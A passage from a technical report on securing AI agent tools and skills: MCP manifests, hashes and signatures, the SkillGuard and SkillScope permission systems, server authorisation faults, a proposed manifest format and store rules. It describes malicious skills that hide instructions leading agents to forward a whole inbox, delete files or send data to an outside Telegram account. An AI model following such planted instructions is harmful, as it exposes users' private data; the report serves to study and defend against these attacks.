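The researchers also didn't measure how accurate the inferred scopes were. A scope that was too narrow could cause the system to flag legitimate access as a violation, and one that was too broad could cause it to miss a real violation. If developers declared the intended folders, there would be much less guesswork, and a client could then enforce the declaration with a sandbox.

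### Signatures and fixed versions

A check before publication applies only to the version the reviewer saw. To detect later changes, a client can pin the approved manifest by storing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. If the developer of `search_mail` rewrites its description, the new hash won't match the stored one, and the client can ask for fresh approval.

A signature can also provide evidence of who published a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. This would help if someone took over the address of a trusted mail integration without getting its key, but not if a dishonest developer signed a false manifest.

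As of March 2026, MCP had no built-in way for clients to verify that a tool was unchanged since its approval. Manifests were unsigned, clients didn't store hashes of approved definitions, and there was no permanent public record of changes. Shen and colleagues list the lack of these checks among their 38 threats.

A hash detects changes only in the content it covers. A hash of the tool definition detects a new description or annotation, but not new code behind the same text. A hash of the whole package also detects changes to the packaged code, but not to code the server downloads when it runs. For a remote server, the client has no package to check, so it can pin only the definition.

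Pinning a tool to one version also delays repairs. A user who had pinned Anthropic's Git server before the fix would have kept the fault. A registry could reduce this problem by flagging unsafe old versions to clients, while still requiring approval for updates that change a tool's declared effects.

### SkillGuard's permissions

On a phone, the operating system blocks access that an app didn't declare. SkillGuard, which Pan and colleagues designed, applies this idea to skills in four steps:

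1. The manifest lists the skill's permissions. Each entry names a capability and tells the system to allow it, ask the user or refuse. An entry can also set limits, such as access only to files in the current workspace.
2. Each permission belongs to one of eight groups, including storage, network and secrets, and has a protection level. Reading source code is "normal", deleting a file is "dangerous" and using the camera is "system". A fourth level, "redact", covers secrets.
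3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which capability the call needs and checks it against the session's permissions. For a shell command, a second model reads the command and its scripts and lists what they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.
4. When an entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse. Approval for a session keeps the entry's original limits.

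The manifest for the invoice-forwarding skill might include this:

```json
{
  "permissions": [
    {
      "capability": "file.read",
      "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true }
    },
    { "capability": "web.post", "effect": "confirm" },
    { "capability": "external_api.call", "effect": "confirm" }
  ]
}
```

If someone later hid an instruction in the skill to delete files, SkillGuard would find no permission for deletion and could block the call.

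The vocabulary seems to cover enough types of resource. Two researchers read 1,260 skills and recorded 1,408 mentions of resources such as files, websites and secrets. All but one of those mentions fitted a predefined type. But a permission that fits the vocabulary can still be too broad to prevent harm.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills, each with a safe version and two malicious ones. In one malicious version the harmful instruction blended in with the rest, and in the other it was obvious. The coding agents Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code ran the skills, each using one of its maker's smaller models. Another language model judged whether the attack and the legitimate task succeeded.

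SkillGuard reduced the attack success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for the blended instructions and from 36.7% to 18.0% for the obvious ones. Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. One skill contained an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outsider, which requires the same permissions as ordinary sending. Another contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document that the agent was allowed to edit.

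All the lost functionality came from Codex, which completed 32 of 41 legitimate tasks with SkillGuard and 40 without. With SkillGuard, average run time rose from 190 to 365 seconds for Codex and from 258 to 343 for Gemini, but fell from 338 to 193 for Claude Code, which tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action. These runs all involved attacks, so they don't show how much SkillGuard would slow a benign skill.

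The researchers approved every declared permission automatically. Since a real user might refuse a suspicious request, they call their results a lower bound on protection. That is true of the prompts, but the manifests were unusually good because two researchers wrote them by hand from the safe versions of the skills. An attacker who publishes a skill would also write its manifest, and could declare network access. Real authors are also careless, as the incomplete `allowed-tools` lists suggest. Protection in ordinary use could therefore be lower than in the test.

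### SkillScope's task-based limits

SkillGuard has no way to distinguish forwarding the invoice that a user asked for from forwarding the whole inbox. SkillScope, a system from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, compares each action with the user's current request. Its rule is:

excessive = sensitive and (not authorised or not necessary)

One real skill in the study tracks periods of focused work and draws a chart of them. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the user's computer. Neither action is necessary if the user asks only for the chart, though sending the report may be fine if the user asks to share it on Telegram.

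SkillScope looks for such actions in advance. It builds a graph of the steps in the skill's instructions and scripts, and a language model picks out steps that may not fit the skill's purpose. For each suspect step, the system writes user requests that would lead to it, then runs the skill on each request with and without the step. If the task still succeeds without the step, the step was unnecessary. A model also judges whether the request authorised the step.

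Finally, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when the request calls for it. The condition stays in the skill's written instructions because people can ask for the same thing in many different words. This relies on the agent's model to follow the condition, and in some tests the model overlooked it among the surrounding text.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 human-labelled skills, half of which contained excessive actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the others. The table compares SkillGuard's results, combined across both kinds of attack, with SkillScope's results after rewriting.

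| | SkillGuard | SkillScope |
|---|---|---|
| What the test counted | Successful attacks in 300 runs | Excessive actions, counted once for each task |
| Without protection | 108 | 472 |
| With protection | 58 | 54 |
| Reduction | 46% | 89% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100 of 124, down from 108 | 249 of 249 |
| Overhead | 25% more tokens on average per run | About 47,000 tokens per skill, spent once |

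The two reductions aren't comparable, because SkillGuard was tested against deliberate attacks and SkillScope mostly on skills that do too much. SkillScope's 89% reduction also leaves out the 35 excessive actions it failed to detect. If all of those remained, the reduction would be about 82%.

SkillScope's best result is that no legitimate task failed under its conditions. When the researchers deleted the excessive actions instead, the agent completed only 144 of the 249 tasks, so the conditions preserve useful functions that deletion removes. But SkillScope appears to have derived its conditions from these same tasks, and it might do worse on requests those tasks don't cover. The rewritten skills also worked in four commercial agents, where excessive actions fell by 86% to 90%.

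The two approaches could complement each other, though neither study tested them together. A permission check could block deletion in a skill that never needs it, while a task-based condition discourages misuse of sending.

### Checking who made the request

A server that enforces permissions must also identify who is making each request. Huang, Dai and colleagues found insecure authorisation in 46.4% of MCP servers. They analysed the code between each incoming tool call and any sensitive operation, such as opening a file. When the effect of an authorisation check was unclear from the code, they called the tool to see whether it ran without asking for authorisation again.

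The faults fell into three overlapping groups. Of the servers in the breakdown, about 24% had tools with no authorisation check, and 4% had tools that checked once and saved the result. The largest group, about 30%, checked during operation but relied on temporary saved state or applied the check inconsistently. The label "requires authorisation" in a manifest would be literally true of many of these servers but would still mislead an administrator.

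The true rate could be higher or lower. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers, and 2,846 of those (53%) were insecure. But the analysis missed 8% to 10% of real authorisation checks in its own evaluation, which could make some secure servers look insecure. The problem was also common among popular servers, those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars.

### Comparing declarations with logs

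Logs can expose false declarations that earlier checks missed. For example, `search_mail` may be declared read-only while the mail provider's log shows that its credential deleted three messages. The provider's log is better evidence than the integration's own, because a dishonest developer could alter the integration's log.

A client can keep useful records too. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe Agentao, which records each permission decision and tool call in a form that an investigator can replay. They claim no formal safety guarantee for it.

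A system should keep its records separate from its permissions. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a log entry can show why the system allowed an action but can never authorise another one. Likewise, declaring that a package needs access to a folder doesn't grant that access. If the system crashes after sending a request, it marks the outcome as unknown instead of blindly resending the request. For `send_mail`, this would avoid a duplicate email. An administrator with direct access to the database can still alter the records.

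Detailed logs are also hard to interpret. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tested a set of rules on records of programs' requests to the operating system. The rules failed in the opposite way from Cisco's scanner, apparently by raising too many alarms. A declaration could help narrow the search, because a deletion by a tool declared read-only deserves attention first.

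### What remains for remote servers

A client can't verify a remote server's internal behaviour by inspecting its code. The developer may publish source code, but with ordinary hosting the client can't confirm that the server runs that version. Testing can't fully verify the behaviour either, because a server could treat a tester differently from other users.

Narrow credentials, such as a read-only token from the mail provider, are the most dependable protection, although they can't stop the server from copying what it reads.

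Network limits control which servers receive data. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes gateways that sit between a company's clients and outside servers and apply the company's access rules. A gateway can block an unapproved server or withhold certain data, but it can't control where data goes once an outside server has it. If the server runs locally, however, a sandbox can block its outgoing connections.

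Outside audits can find faults without access to the developer's code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports live tests of 414 internet-facing servers, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. Such tests can reveal that a stranger can call a tool, but not that the developer keeps private copies. To detect that, an auditor needs access to the developer's systems, and the findings may be out of date after the next change.

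Liability can cover promises that nobody can check at the time. For example, a company could require a supplier to pay damages if the supplier stores mail it promised to delete. This gives the supplier a reason to write an accurate declaration, but only if someone is likely to discover a breach and the supplier can pay. A person who installs a free mail integration from an anonymous developer can't count on either condition, and would be wise to connect only a mailbox whose exposure would do them little harm.

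## What should a manifest contain?

A sandbox can confine a tool to one folder, and a reviewer can look for undeclared deletions, but both work much better with a declaration to compare against. Each field in that declaration takes every developer some effort to fill in and is another chance to make a mistake, so a standard needs a way to decide which fields are worth including.

### Five tests for a new field

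In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers proposed five tentative questions for judging new annotations:

1. **What client behaviour does it enable?** If no client would act differently, the annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol.
2. **Does it need trust to be useful?** A display title is useful from any server, because the worst outcome is a bad name. A claim that `delete_mail` only moves messages to a bin is useful only from a server the client trusts.
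3. **Could `_meta` hold it instead?** A private field may be enough within one organisation. It also lets developers try out an idea in production before they propose it for everyone.
4. **Does it help with combinations?** A client can put "returns private data" on `search_mail` together with "sends data out" on `send_mail`. It can do much less with a fact that concerns only one tool.
5. **Is it a hint or a contract?** A field that is valuable only when true belongs in a contract.

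These questions were written for clients, but a manifest has other readers too. A security contact, for example, makes no difference when a tool is called, but an investigator needs it after an incident. For a manifest, the first question therefore works better as "whose decision would this change?"

The fifth question is also too strict for some facts about data. "The server deletes search queries after 30 days" is useful only if true, and client software cannot enforce it. But an administrator choosing between two mail integrations still needs to know this, and can write it into the supplier's contract. It is reasonable to require that somebody can check such a field, even if only an auditor with access to the developer's systems.

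### What published proposals include

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. None of the ten benchmarks among them measured whether tools exceed their declared scope, because none included permission manifests. The researchers sketched a manifest for a server that reads and writes files, which they present as an illustration and not a specification. It has five parts:

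- the publisher's identity and the version
- each operation, with the type of every argument
- the permissions each operation needs, limited to one folder
- a grant of access that expires after an hour or 100 calls
- a signature

The sketch is a good starting point, but three details need changing. It lists no side effects for the file-reading tool, although reading a file can put a password into the model's input. It also requires file paths to start with `./`, but `./../.aws/credentials` meets that requirement and leads out of the folder. The folder limit therefore protects the user only if software works out where each path leads. The researchers' sample policy adds a check for such paths. Finally, the client or administrator should decide how long a grant lasts. A developer can suggest an hour but shouldn't set the terms of its own access.

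Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, describe a skill by five components:

S = (M, W, P, T, V)

M is the descriptive metadata, W the workflow, P the permissions it needs, T the tools and services it uses, and V its origin and version. Listing T separately is useful because an update can replace a harmless tool with a more powerful one without changing the description. But the model has no component for effects or for what happens to data afterwards. A skill that forwards one invoice could have the same permissions and tools as one that forwards the whole inbox.

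Other proposals focus on the computer that runs the software. *AgentBound* (2025) gives each MCP server a manifest with permissions in five categories: files, the operating system, the network, peripherals such as the camera, and a catch-all that includes location and the clipboard. If an agent tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops execution. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes only four capabilities: contacting a named host, reading a file, changing a file reversibly, and changing a file irreversibly.

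Software can enforce both of these vocabularies, which is a considerable advantage, but they describe little of what the mail integration does. If it ran on the user's computer, it might need only a network connection to the mail provider, and its manifest would look the same whether it could search messages or erase them. A mail client also needs information about what the tools do to the mail account.

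*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a manifest that covers far more, because it describes a whole agent. It includes allowed domains, request rates, data-retention policies, rules on which data may go where, and the actions that need human confirmation, such as sending email. A company that builds and runs an agent can decide all of these, but the developer of a tool like `send_mail` can't, because some users want to confirm every message and others don't.

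Three individuals submitted related drafts in June and July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. All three are early individual drafts:

- van Bussel (2026), in *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)*, proposes one profile format for agents, platforms, tools and models. It covers identity, supported capabilities, trust and cost, among other things.
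- Jernalczyk (2026), in *AgentManifest*, proposes a file in which websites tell agents what they can do there. Servers would have to enforce authorisation and consent in software, because instructions in a prompt are not a security boundary.
- Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, proposes no format but identifies four gaps in MCP's November 2025 specification.

The first gap Pelov identifies is that a developer can't signal that a tool's schemas are complete. The second is that nobody except the developer vouches for them. The third is that tool definitions carry no version number or hash, so nothing connects the definition an administrator reviewed to the one in use when the model calls the tool. The fourth is that errors are free text. If `send_mail` fails halfway, the developer has no standard place to state whether the message went out or whether the client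 can safely try again.

In *InterSAGE* (2026), the distributor signs a skill's manifest, and the operator of the service signs a tool's manifest. The permissions in either manifest must fall within the limits already set for the agent. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent loses access whenever the hash of its skill list changes. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only public details such as the name, version and interface.

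### A proposed set of fields

The table below is this report's own synthesis of these proposals and the evidence about missing and false declarations. No standards body has adopted it.

| Field | Reader | Decision it changes | Who can verify it | Safe default if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and version | Registry, administrator | Whether to list or approve this release | The registry, through a web domain or account | Treat as unknown and unreviewed |
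| Operations and effects | Client | Run the call, ask first or refuse | A reviewer with the code; for an online account, its provider | It can do anything its credentials allow |
| Resources and scope | Client | Which folders and hosts to open up | A sandbox, if the tool runs locally | No local access |
| Data read, stored and sent, with destinations | User, administrator, client | Which account to connect; when to restrict sending | The client for results; an auditor for storage | Private, untrusted, kept and shared |
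| Reversibility | Client | Whether to warn before a call | A tester with a trial account | Nobody can undo it |
| Credentials | Administrator | Which token to issue | The service that issues the token | Issue none |
| Dependencies | Registry, administrator | Whether to block a release with a faulty package | A reviewer with the package | It contains unreviewed code |
| Logging | Investigator | Where to look after an incident | The administrator, with a test call | No usable log exists |
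| Contact and incident reporting | User, investigator | Whom to tell, and when to expect a warning | The registry, with a test message | Nobody will respond |
| Expiry and signature | Client, registry | Accept the manifest or ask for a new review | The client, with the publisher's public key | Treat as unsigned and out of date |

The defaults in the last column depend on whether software enforces the field. If it does, a missing entry means no access, so a developer who forgets to list a folder will discover the mistake in the first test, as Android developers do when they forget a permission. Otherwise, a missing entry means the worst case, so that leaving out an effect never makes a tool look safer.

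A manifest must distinguish "none" from no answer. Pelov observes that an MCP client can't tell whether missing information means "not applicable" or "unspecified". A developer whose server shares nothing should therefore have to write an empty list. Jernalczyk applies the same principle to whole manifests, arguing that an agent that finds no manifest on a website should not infer that unsupported actions are safe.

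Assuming the worst at every call would soon tire users, so it would be better to deal with most gaps in a manifest once, before installation. A registry could hold back an integration with missing answers, or a client could show one warning that the developer hasn't described what the tools do.

### A manifest for the mail integration

In this example manifest, the integration runs on the developer's server and `delete_mail` erases messages permanently. The field names are invented, and the hash and signature are shortened.

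```json
{
  "format": "0.1",
  "publisher": "example.com",
  "name": "mail",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "definitions": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "contact": "security@example.com",
  "runs": "remote",
  "credentials": ["mail.full-access"],
  "reach": ["mail.example.net"],
  "stores": [{ "data": "search queries", "days": 30 }],
  "shares": [],
  "tools": {
    "search_mail": {
      "changes": [],
      "undo": "not needed",
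      "private": ["correspondence"],
      "untrusted": true,
      "sends_to": []
    },
    "send_mail": {
      "changes": ["add"],
      "undo": "none",
      "private": [],
      "untrusted": false,
      "sends_to": ["argument:to"]
    },
    "delete_mail": {
      "changes": ["delete"],
      "undo": "none",
      "private": [],
      "untrusted": false,
      "sends_to": []
    }
  },
  "extensions": {
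    "max_messages": { "search_mail": 50, "send_mail": 1, "delete_mail": 1 },
    "logs": "mail provider",
    "packages": "on request",
    "breach_notice_hours": 72,
    "valid_until": "2027-06-30"
  },
  "signature": "MEUCIQ..."
}
```

The lines above `tools` describe the whole integration.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `format` | The version of the manifest format. A client that doesn't recognise it should ask for a review. |
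| `publisher`, `name` | Who publishes the integration and what it is called. The registry confirms that the publisher controls the domain. |
| `version` | The release that these answers describe. |
| `definitions` | A hash of the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, so that a client can detect changes after approval. |
| `contact` | Where to report a fault or an incident. |
| `runs` | The code runs on the developer's server, so the client can't inspect it or put it in a sandbox. |
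| `credentials` | The integration needs a token for full access to the mailbox. |
| `reach` | The outside hosts it contacts. A local server would also list folders here, and a sandbox could enforce the list. |
| `stores` | The server keeps search queries for 30 days and keeps nothing else. |
| `shares` | The developer passes no data to other companies, apart from what a tool sends on the user's instruction. |

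The `credentials` line shows that the token allows far more than the three tools do, a problem the tool descriptions would not show. An administrator could ask the developer to move messages to the bin instead, which would allow a narrower token.

Each tool then has five lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `changes` | What a call can do outside the model: `add`, `edit`, `delete`, `pay`, or `run` for commands that the model writes. An empty list means nothing. |
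| `undo` | Who can reverse the change: `user`, `agent` or `none`. It doesn't cover disclosure, which nobody can reliably reverse. |
| `private` | The kinds of private data in the result. |
| `untrusted` | Whether the result can contain text from strangers. |
| `sends_to` | Where the call can send data, apart from the integration's own server and the service it works with. |

For `send_mail`, the value `argument:to` means that the tool's `to` argument determines the destination. The client can read that argument before the call and prompt the user only if the address is new. This handles one common case where risk depends on the arguments, without an extra request to the server. A tool that opens web pages would use `argument:url` in the same way.

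The remaining lines are optional, except for the signature, which covers everything above it. `max_messages` limits how much one call can read, send or delete. An investigator can use `logs` to find the mail provider's records, and `packages` means the developer will supply a list of third-party code on request. The developer also promises to warn users within 72 hours of discovering a breach. The manifest needs renewing after June 2027.

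A client can work out three of MCP's four hints from these answers:

- read-only = `changes` is empty
- destructive = `changes` includes `edit`, `delete` or `run`
- open-world = `untrusted` is true, or `sends_to` is not empty

For the three mail tools, deriving the hints this way gives the same values as writing them by hand. Developers would still have to set `idempotentHint` themselves, because nothing in the manifest distinguishes deleting a message twice from sending it twice. *MCP Tool Annotations* (StackOne, 2026) describes a precedent. The company, which supplies tools to agents, now generates MCP's hints from an `effects` field on each action.

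The extra detail fixes two problems with MCP's hints. MCP counts sending mail as non-destructive, but here `undo` is `none` for both `send_mail` and `delete_mail`, so a client can warn before either. The `private`, `untrusted` and `sends_to` fields correspond to the three parts of the lethal trifecta, so a client can check whether any combination of tools has all three.

A dishonest developer could still give false answers in a manifest, for example by leaving a second recipient out of `sends_to` or by storing messages without disclosing it. A client should treat answers from an unknown publisher with the same caution as hints from an untrusted server.

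Developers could try these fields without waiting for a change to MCP. Each tool's five lines fit in `_meta`, under a key such as `com.example/effects`. The MCP schema reserves some prefixes, such as `mcp.dev/`, for the protocol. The lines about the whole integration might fit in the server card, a proposal that the MCP index now lists as final.

### How long should the form be?

Everything outside `extensions` in this manifest is the required core. A development kit or registry could fill in the format, publisher, name, version, hash and signature. The developer would then answer six questions about the integration and five about each tool, or 21 for the mail integration with its three tools. The working servers in Afsar's random sample had about 14 tools each, so each would need about 76 answers. A kit would need to draft answers from the code and let developers apply one answer to many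 tools.

A short manifest has advantages. Skill authors and Android developers often leave existing forms incomplete, and more questions would lead to more guesses. Important answers can also be harder to find in a long manifest, and a field is useless to a client that has no rule for it.

Length can't be the only reason developers leave manifests incomplete, because MCP's behavioural hints are only four yes-or-no questions, and developers who skip them tend to do so for every tool on a server. Giving developers a reason to fill in a form might therefore increase completion more than cutting it from ten questions to five.

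Administrators have the best case for a richer vocabulary. A hospital wants to know which tools return patient records, and a law firm needs to know whether a tool can destroy messages that a court has ordered the firm to keep. If the standard has no fields for this information, each organisation will write its own questionnaire, and developers will have to fill in many long forms instead of one.

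Some evidence suggests that people can apply a fairly large vocabulary of permissions consistently. When Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard, two of them independently wrote manifests for skills by choosing permissions from a fixed catalogue. The manifests averaged 7.4 permissions per skill, and the two researchers agreed very closely (kappa 0.91). But both knew the catalogue well and could run the skills before answering, so an ordinary developer might do much worse.

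The same researchers catalogued 21 types of resource. Six of these, led by files and source code, made up 74% of the mentions in the skills they read, while four types never appeared. A short list of resource types can therefore cover most tools, but it will not cover some of the tools that matter most to a particular organisation.

A small core with optional extensions has some of the benefits of both short and long forms, provided that the core answers always describe the worst case. An extension may narrow an answer or add information, but it must not reveal a danger that the core answers rule out. For example, the core might state that a chat tool can send data outside the company, and an extension might add that the tool can post only to three named channels. A client that doesn't support the extension would ask for approval more often than necessary, which is a safe way to fail.

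The core and the extensions need different rules for unfamiliar terms. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* rejects any manifest that contains an unknown capability. This is sensible for the core, because a client can't determine how dangerous an unfamiliar value of `changes` is. But if the rule also applied to extensions, adding a hospital's field for patient records to a manifest would make every other client reject the tool.

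Another reason to put dependencies among the extensions is that version information in a manifest can show attackers which components are outdated and vulnerable, as Shen and colleagues warn. Registries and administrators have good reason to see the package list, but the developer doesn't have to publish it to everyone who connects.

These fields are untested. Before making the core compulsory, a standards body should have several developers fill it in for the same tools and measure how often they agree. They might disagree on `untrusted`, for example over whether a colleague's message counts as text from a stranger. If so, the question would need clearer wording or an example before any client relied on the answers.

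### Should developers rate their own tools?

The core does not include a risk score, although one would be easy to add and many readers would welcome it. Developers know their own code, and few would exaggerate its dangers, so a high score from a developer would usually deserve attention.

But the score does badly on the maintainers' five questions. It would change what a client does, which is in its favour. However, a client would have to trust a low score before using it to skip a prompt. Scores also can't be combined. Under Iyer and Babu's levels, `search_mail` and a web reader would both be low-risk, yet together they complete the trifecta. A score can't become a contract either, because no credential or sandbox can enforce "medium".

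It is also nearly impossible to prove a risk score wrong. If a manifest rates `delete_mail` as medium risk, the developer can always defend the rating by saying that most people keep backups. But a reviewer can disprove a claim that the tool changes nothing by calling it on a trial account and showing that a message has gone.

A score could also influence the model's choice of tool. Badhe and Tiwari list fabricated ratings and certifications among the ways a malicious skill can get a model to select it. They also list skills that declare fewer permissions than they need. Leaving out the score therefore doesn't remove the incentive to look safe, but it does limit developers to claims that someone can test.

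SkillGuard has a better way to produce levels. It fixes protection levels in a shared catalogue, and a skill's author can't lower them. A client could likewise calculate a score from the core answers. A registry or an independent reviewer could also publish a score, as long as it carries the reviewer's name and signature and identifies the version they examined.

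## Who could make tool developers adopt a common standard?

The developer of the mail integration has little to gain from declaring that `delete_mail` erases messages permanently. The tool works without the label, and most of the benefit of the developer's effort goes to users, administrators and investigators. An accurate label may even put users off if a client responds to it with an extra prompt.

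At one minute per answer, a developer could complete the core proposed above for a typical server in a little over an hour. But developers gain nothing from doing so unless clients use the answers, and most of the clients that Yao and colleagues examined ignored destructive hints. Client makers, in turn, have little reason to build features around hints that most tools lack. An outside body could break this deadlock by requiring the answers or by rewarding developers who give them.

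### The MCP project and its foundation

The MCP project controls the vocabulary. As of November 2026, the Model Context Protocol process for adding something like a new hint has four main steps:

1. A working group agrees to sponsor the proposal. The Core Maintainers, who set the project's overall direction, can also do so but rarely will.
2. The author builds a working prototype that reviewers can run.
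3. The Core Maintainers vote over seven days. More than half of them must vote in favour, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.
4. The author writes the specification text. If the proposal changes how the protocol visibly behaves, it also needs a test that other developers can run.

The project closes any proposal that has not found a sponsor within 180 days, although the author can revive it later. The Tool Annotations Interest Group can't sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group that can. Starting one is the obvious next step if the interest group wants its recommendations to reach a vote.

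The Model Context Protocol charter of April 2026 lists eight members of the interest group. Three work for GitHub, two for Microsoft (which owns GitHub), and one each for OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. Most of them work for companies that build clients. They should know what a client can do with a hint, but they may pay less attention to what an investigator or a hospital administrator needs.

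Model Context Protocol governance rules admit only individuals, not companies, and give the final decision to the Lead Maintainers. Employers still matter in practice because large firms can pay people to work on the project. For example, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that an Amazon Web Services engineer had become a Core Maintainer.

Since December 2025, the project has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Willison (2025) lists the eight founding "platinum" members, which each paid $350,000: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the move, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps full autonomy over its technical direction. Paying for membership therefore doesn't give a company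 control of the specification. The board could perhaps fund software that drafts annotations from code, but it can't order the project to add a field.

Even a successful proposal would only make a new hint available. The project could make annotations compulsory, but most tools in Afsar's random sample would then break the rules, and clients would have a strong reason to keep accepting those tools. Removing a bad hint is also slow. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a policy that requires deprecated features to keep working for at least 12 months.

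### A shared package without risk fields

Large firms can agree on a manifest quickly when it leaves out the contentious parts. On 6 August 2026, Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package for skills and MCP servers. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Developers had their own reason to want it, because they previously had to maintain a separate manifest for each client.

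The smallest valid manifest contains only the format's version and the plugin's name. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains that the format deliberately leaves permissions, approvals, sandboxing, publisher identity and signatures to others. A developer could therefore package the mail integration correctly without disclosing that it can delete data.

The software developer Dax Raad called the format "a thin standard" and predicted that its useful parts would end up in extensions for particular clients, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*. He has a point about declarations of effects, but the narrow scope also made agreement easier, and effect fields could now be added to the format. Its steering committee will consider a new feature if several clients need it and their makers are prepared to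 give it the same meaning. Effect fields don't yet qualify, because clients don't agree on what the existing hints mean.

### NIST's voluntary guidelines

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot compel developers to adopt a standard. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, consists of voluntary guidelines to inform industry-written standards, work on barriers between agent protocols, and research into how agents identify themselves. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. The plan does not mention a format for declaring what tools do.

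Two industry coalitions answered the request for information, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarised their comments. The Cybersecurity Coalition advised NIST to build on existing standards and argued that nobody can manage an agent without understanding its permissions and connections. The Better Identity Coalition asked for precise, limited ways for people to delegate tasks to agents. Both points support better declarations, but neither coalition proposes a manifest in the summarised comments.

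By May, the Center was working on barriers to adopting agents in healthcare, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). At the same event, NIST's Jesse Dunietz said the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older systems that make predictions from data. A detailed federal vocabulary for tools therefore seems unlikely soon. NIST could still be influential if government buyers or large companies wrote its guidelines into their contracts.

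### What the stores require

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest towards making tool developers adopt a common standard, because both can refuse to list a tool. The table compares their rules for MCP servers in autumn 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hints on every tool | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, each set to true or false | A title, and either `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` |
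| Data handling | A privacy policy covering data collected, purposes, recipients and retention | A privacy policy, plus answers about health data, sponsored content and who controls the underlying service |
| Check before listing | Automatic scan, then review using the developer's test cases | Automatic scan; reviewers test every tool only for a "Verified" label |
| Check after listing | Daily scan | Anthropic may test at any time but has no duty to |
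| Result of a false declaration | Rejection or removal | Rejection or removal; the developer has also guaranteed that the information is accurate |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also require descriptions to match each tool's behaviour and disclose side effects. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to supply five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should refuse or ask for clarification, and a test account if the plugin requires a login. A reviewer could use the test account to check whether `search_mail` marks messages as read.

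The daily scan checks for changes made after approval. If the developer rewrites the description of `search_mail` and the scan flags the change, OpenAI keeps using the approved version. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes the scan. But the scan, like a hash of the tool definition, probably wouldn't reveal new code behind an unchanged description.

Anthropic's checklist disallows tools that combine reading and writing, which would rule out `manage_mail`. It also gives developers a reason to care about the hints, because Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time but always asks before running destructive ones. Developers therefore benefit from labelling `search_mail` honestly, but they would benefit just as much from falsely labelling `delete_mail` as read-only.

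By default, Anthropic lists a server that passes its automatic scan as a "Community" connector, without human review. Anthropic warns that even the "Verified" label is not a security audit, and developers can change their tools after review. The main deterrent is Anthropic's directory terms, under which developers guarantee that their information is accurate and up to date, and agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. These terms give an established company something to lose, but they do little to deter an anonymous developer.

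### Evidence that store rules change behaviour

Missing annotations caused 30% of rejections from Anthropic's directory, according to an Anthropic help page from spring 2026. Anthropic therefore enforced its annotation requirement, and many developers had overlooked it even when applying to the directory. The figure doesn't show how many of them then added correct annotations.

OpenAI checks whether hints are plausible as well as whether they exist. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a rejection message saying that the hints "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation listed incorrect or missing hints as a common cause of rejection and required a detailed justification for each one. By late October, OpenAI had dropped the justifications and relied on automatic review, which developers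 could appeal. The change saves developers work but removes a written explanation that could have helped a reviewer tell a mistake from a lie.

No published study appears to have compared the hints on listed tools with the tools' code. The stores have probably reduced the number of hints left blank, but nobody outside them can tell how many of the completed hints are true.

### One hint with several definitions

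Store rules have also begun to change what MCP's hints mean. The three mail tools would get the same values under each set of rules, with two exceptions:

| Hint | MCP | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint` on `send_mail` | False, because sending only adds a message | True, because nobody can reliably recall an email | Unclear: required for tools that "modify or delete data" |
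| `openWorldHint` on `search_mail` | Best set to true, because strangers can write to the mailbox | May be false, because the tool reads one private account | Not required |

OpenAI's definition of "destructive" is more useful than MCP's to someone about to email a tax return to a stranger, but its definition of "open world" is less useful for spotting prompt injection. A server normally sends the same hints to every client, so a developer who follows OpenAI's definitions may mislead a client that expects MCP's.

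If developers instead declared a tool's effects, as in the manifest proposed above, each client could apply its own definition of "destructive", which would avoid much of this conflict.

### Tools that the stores never see

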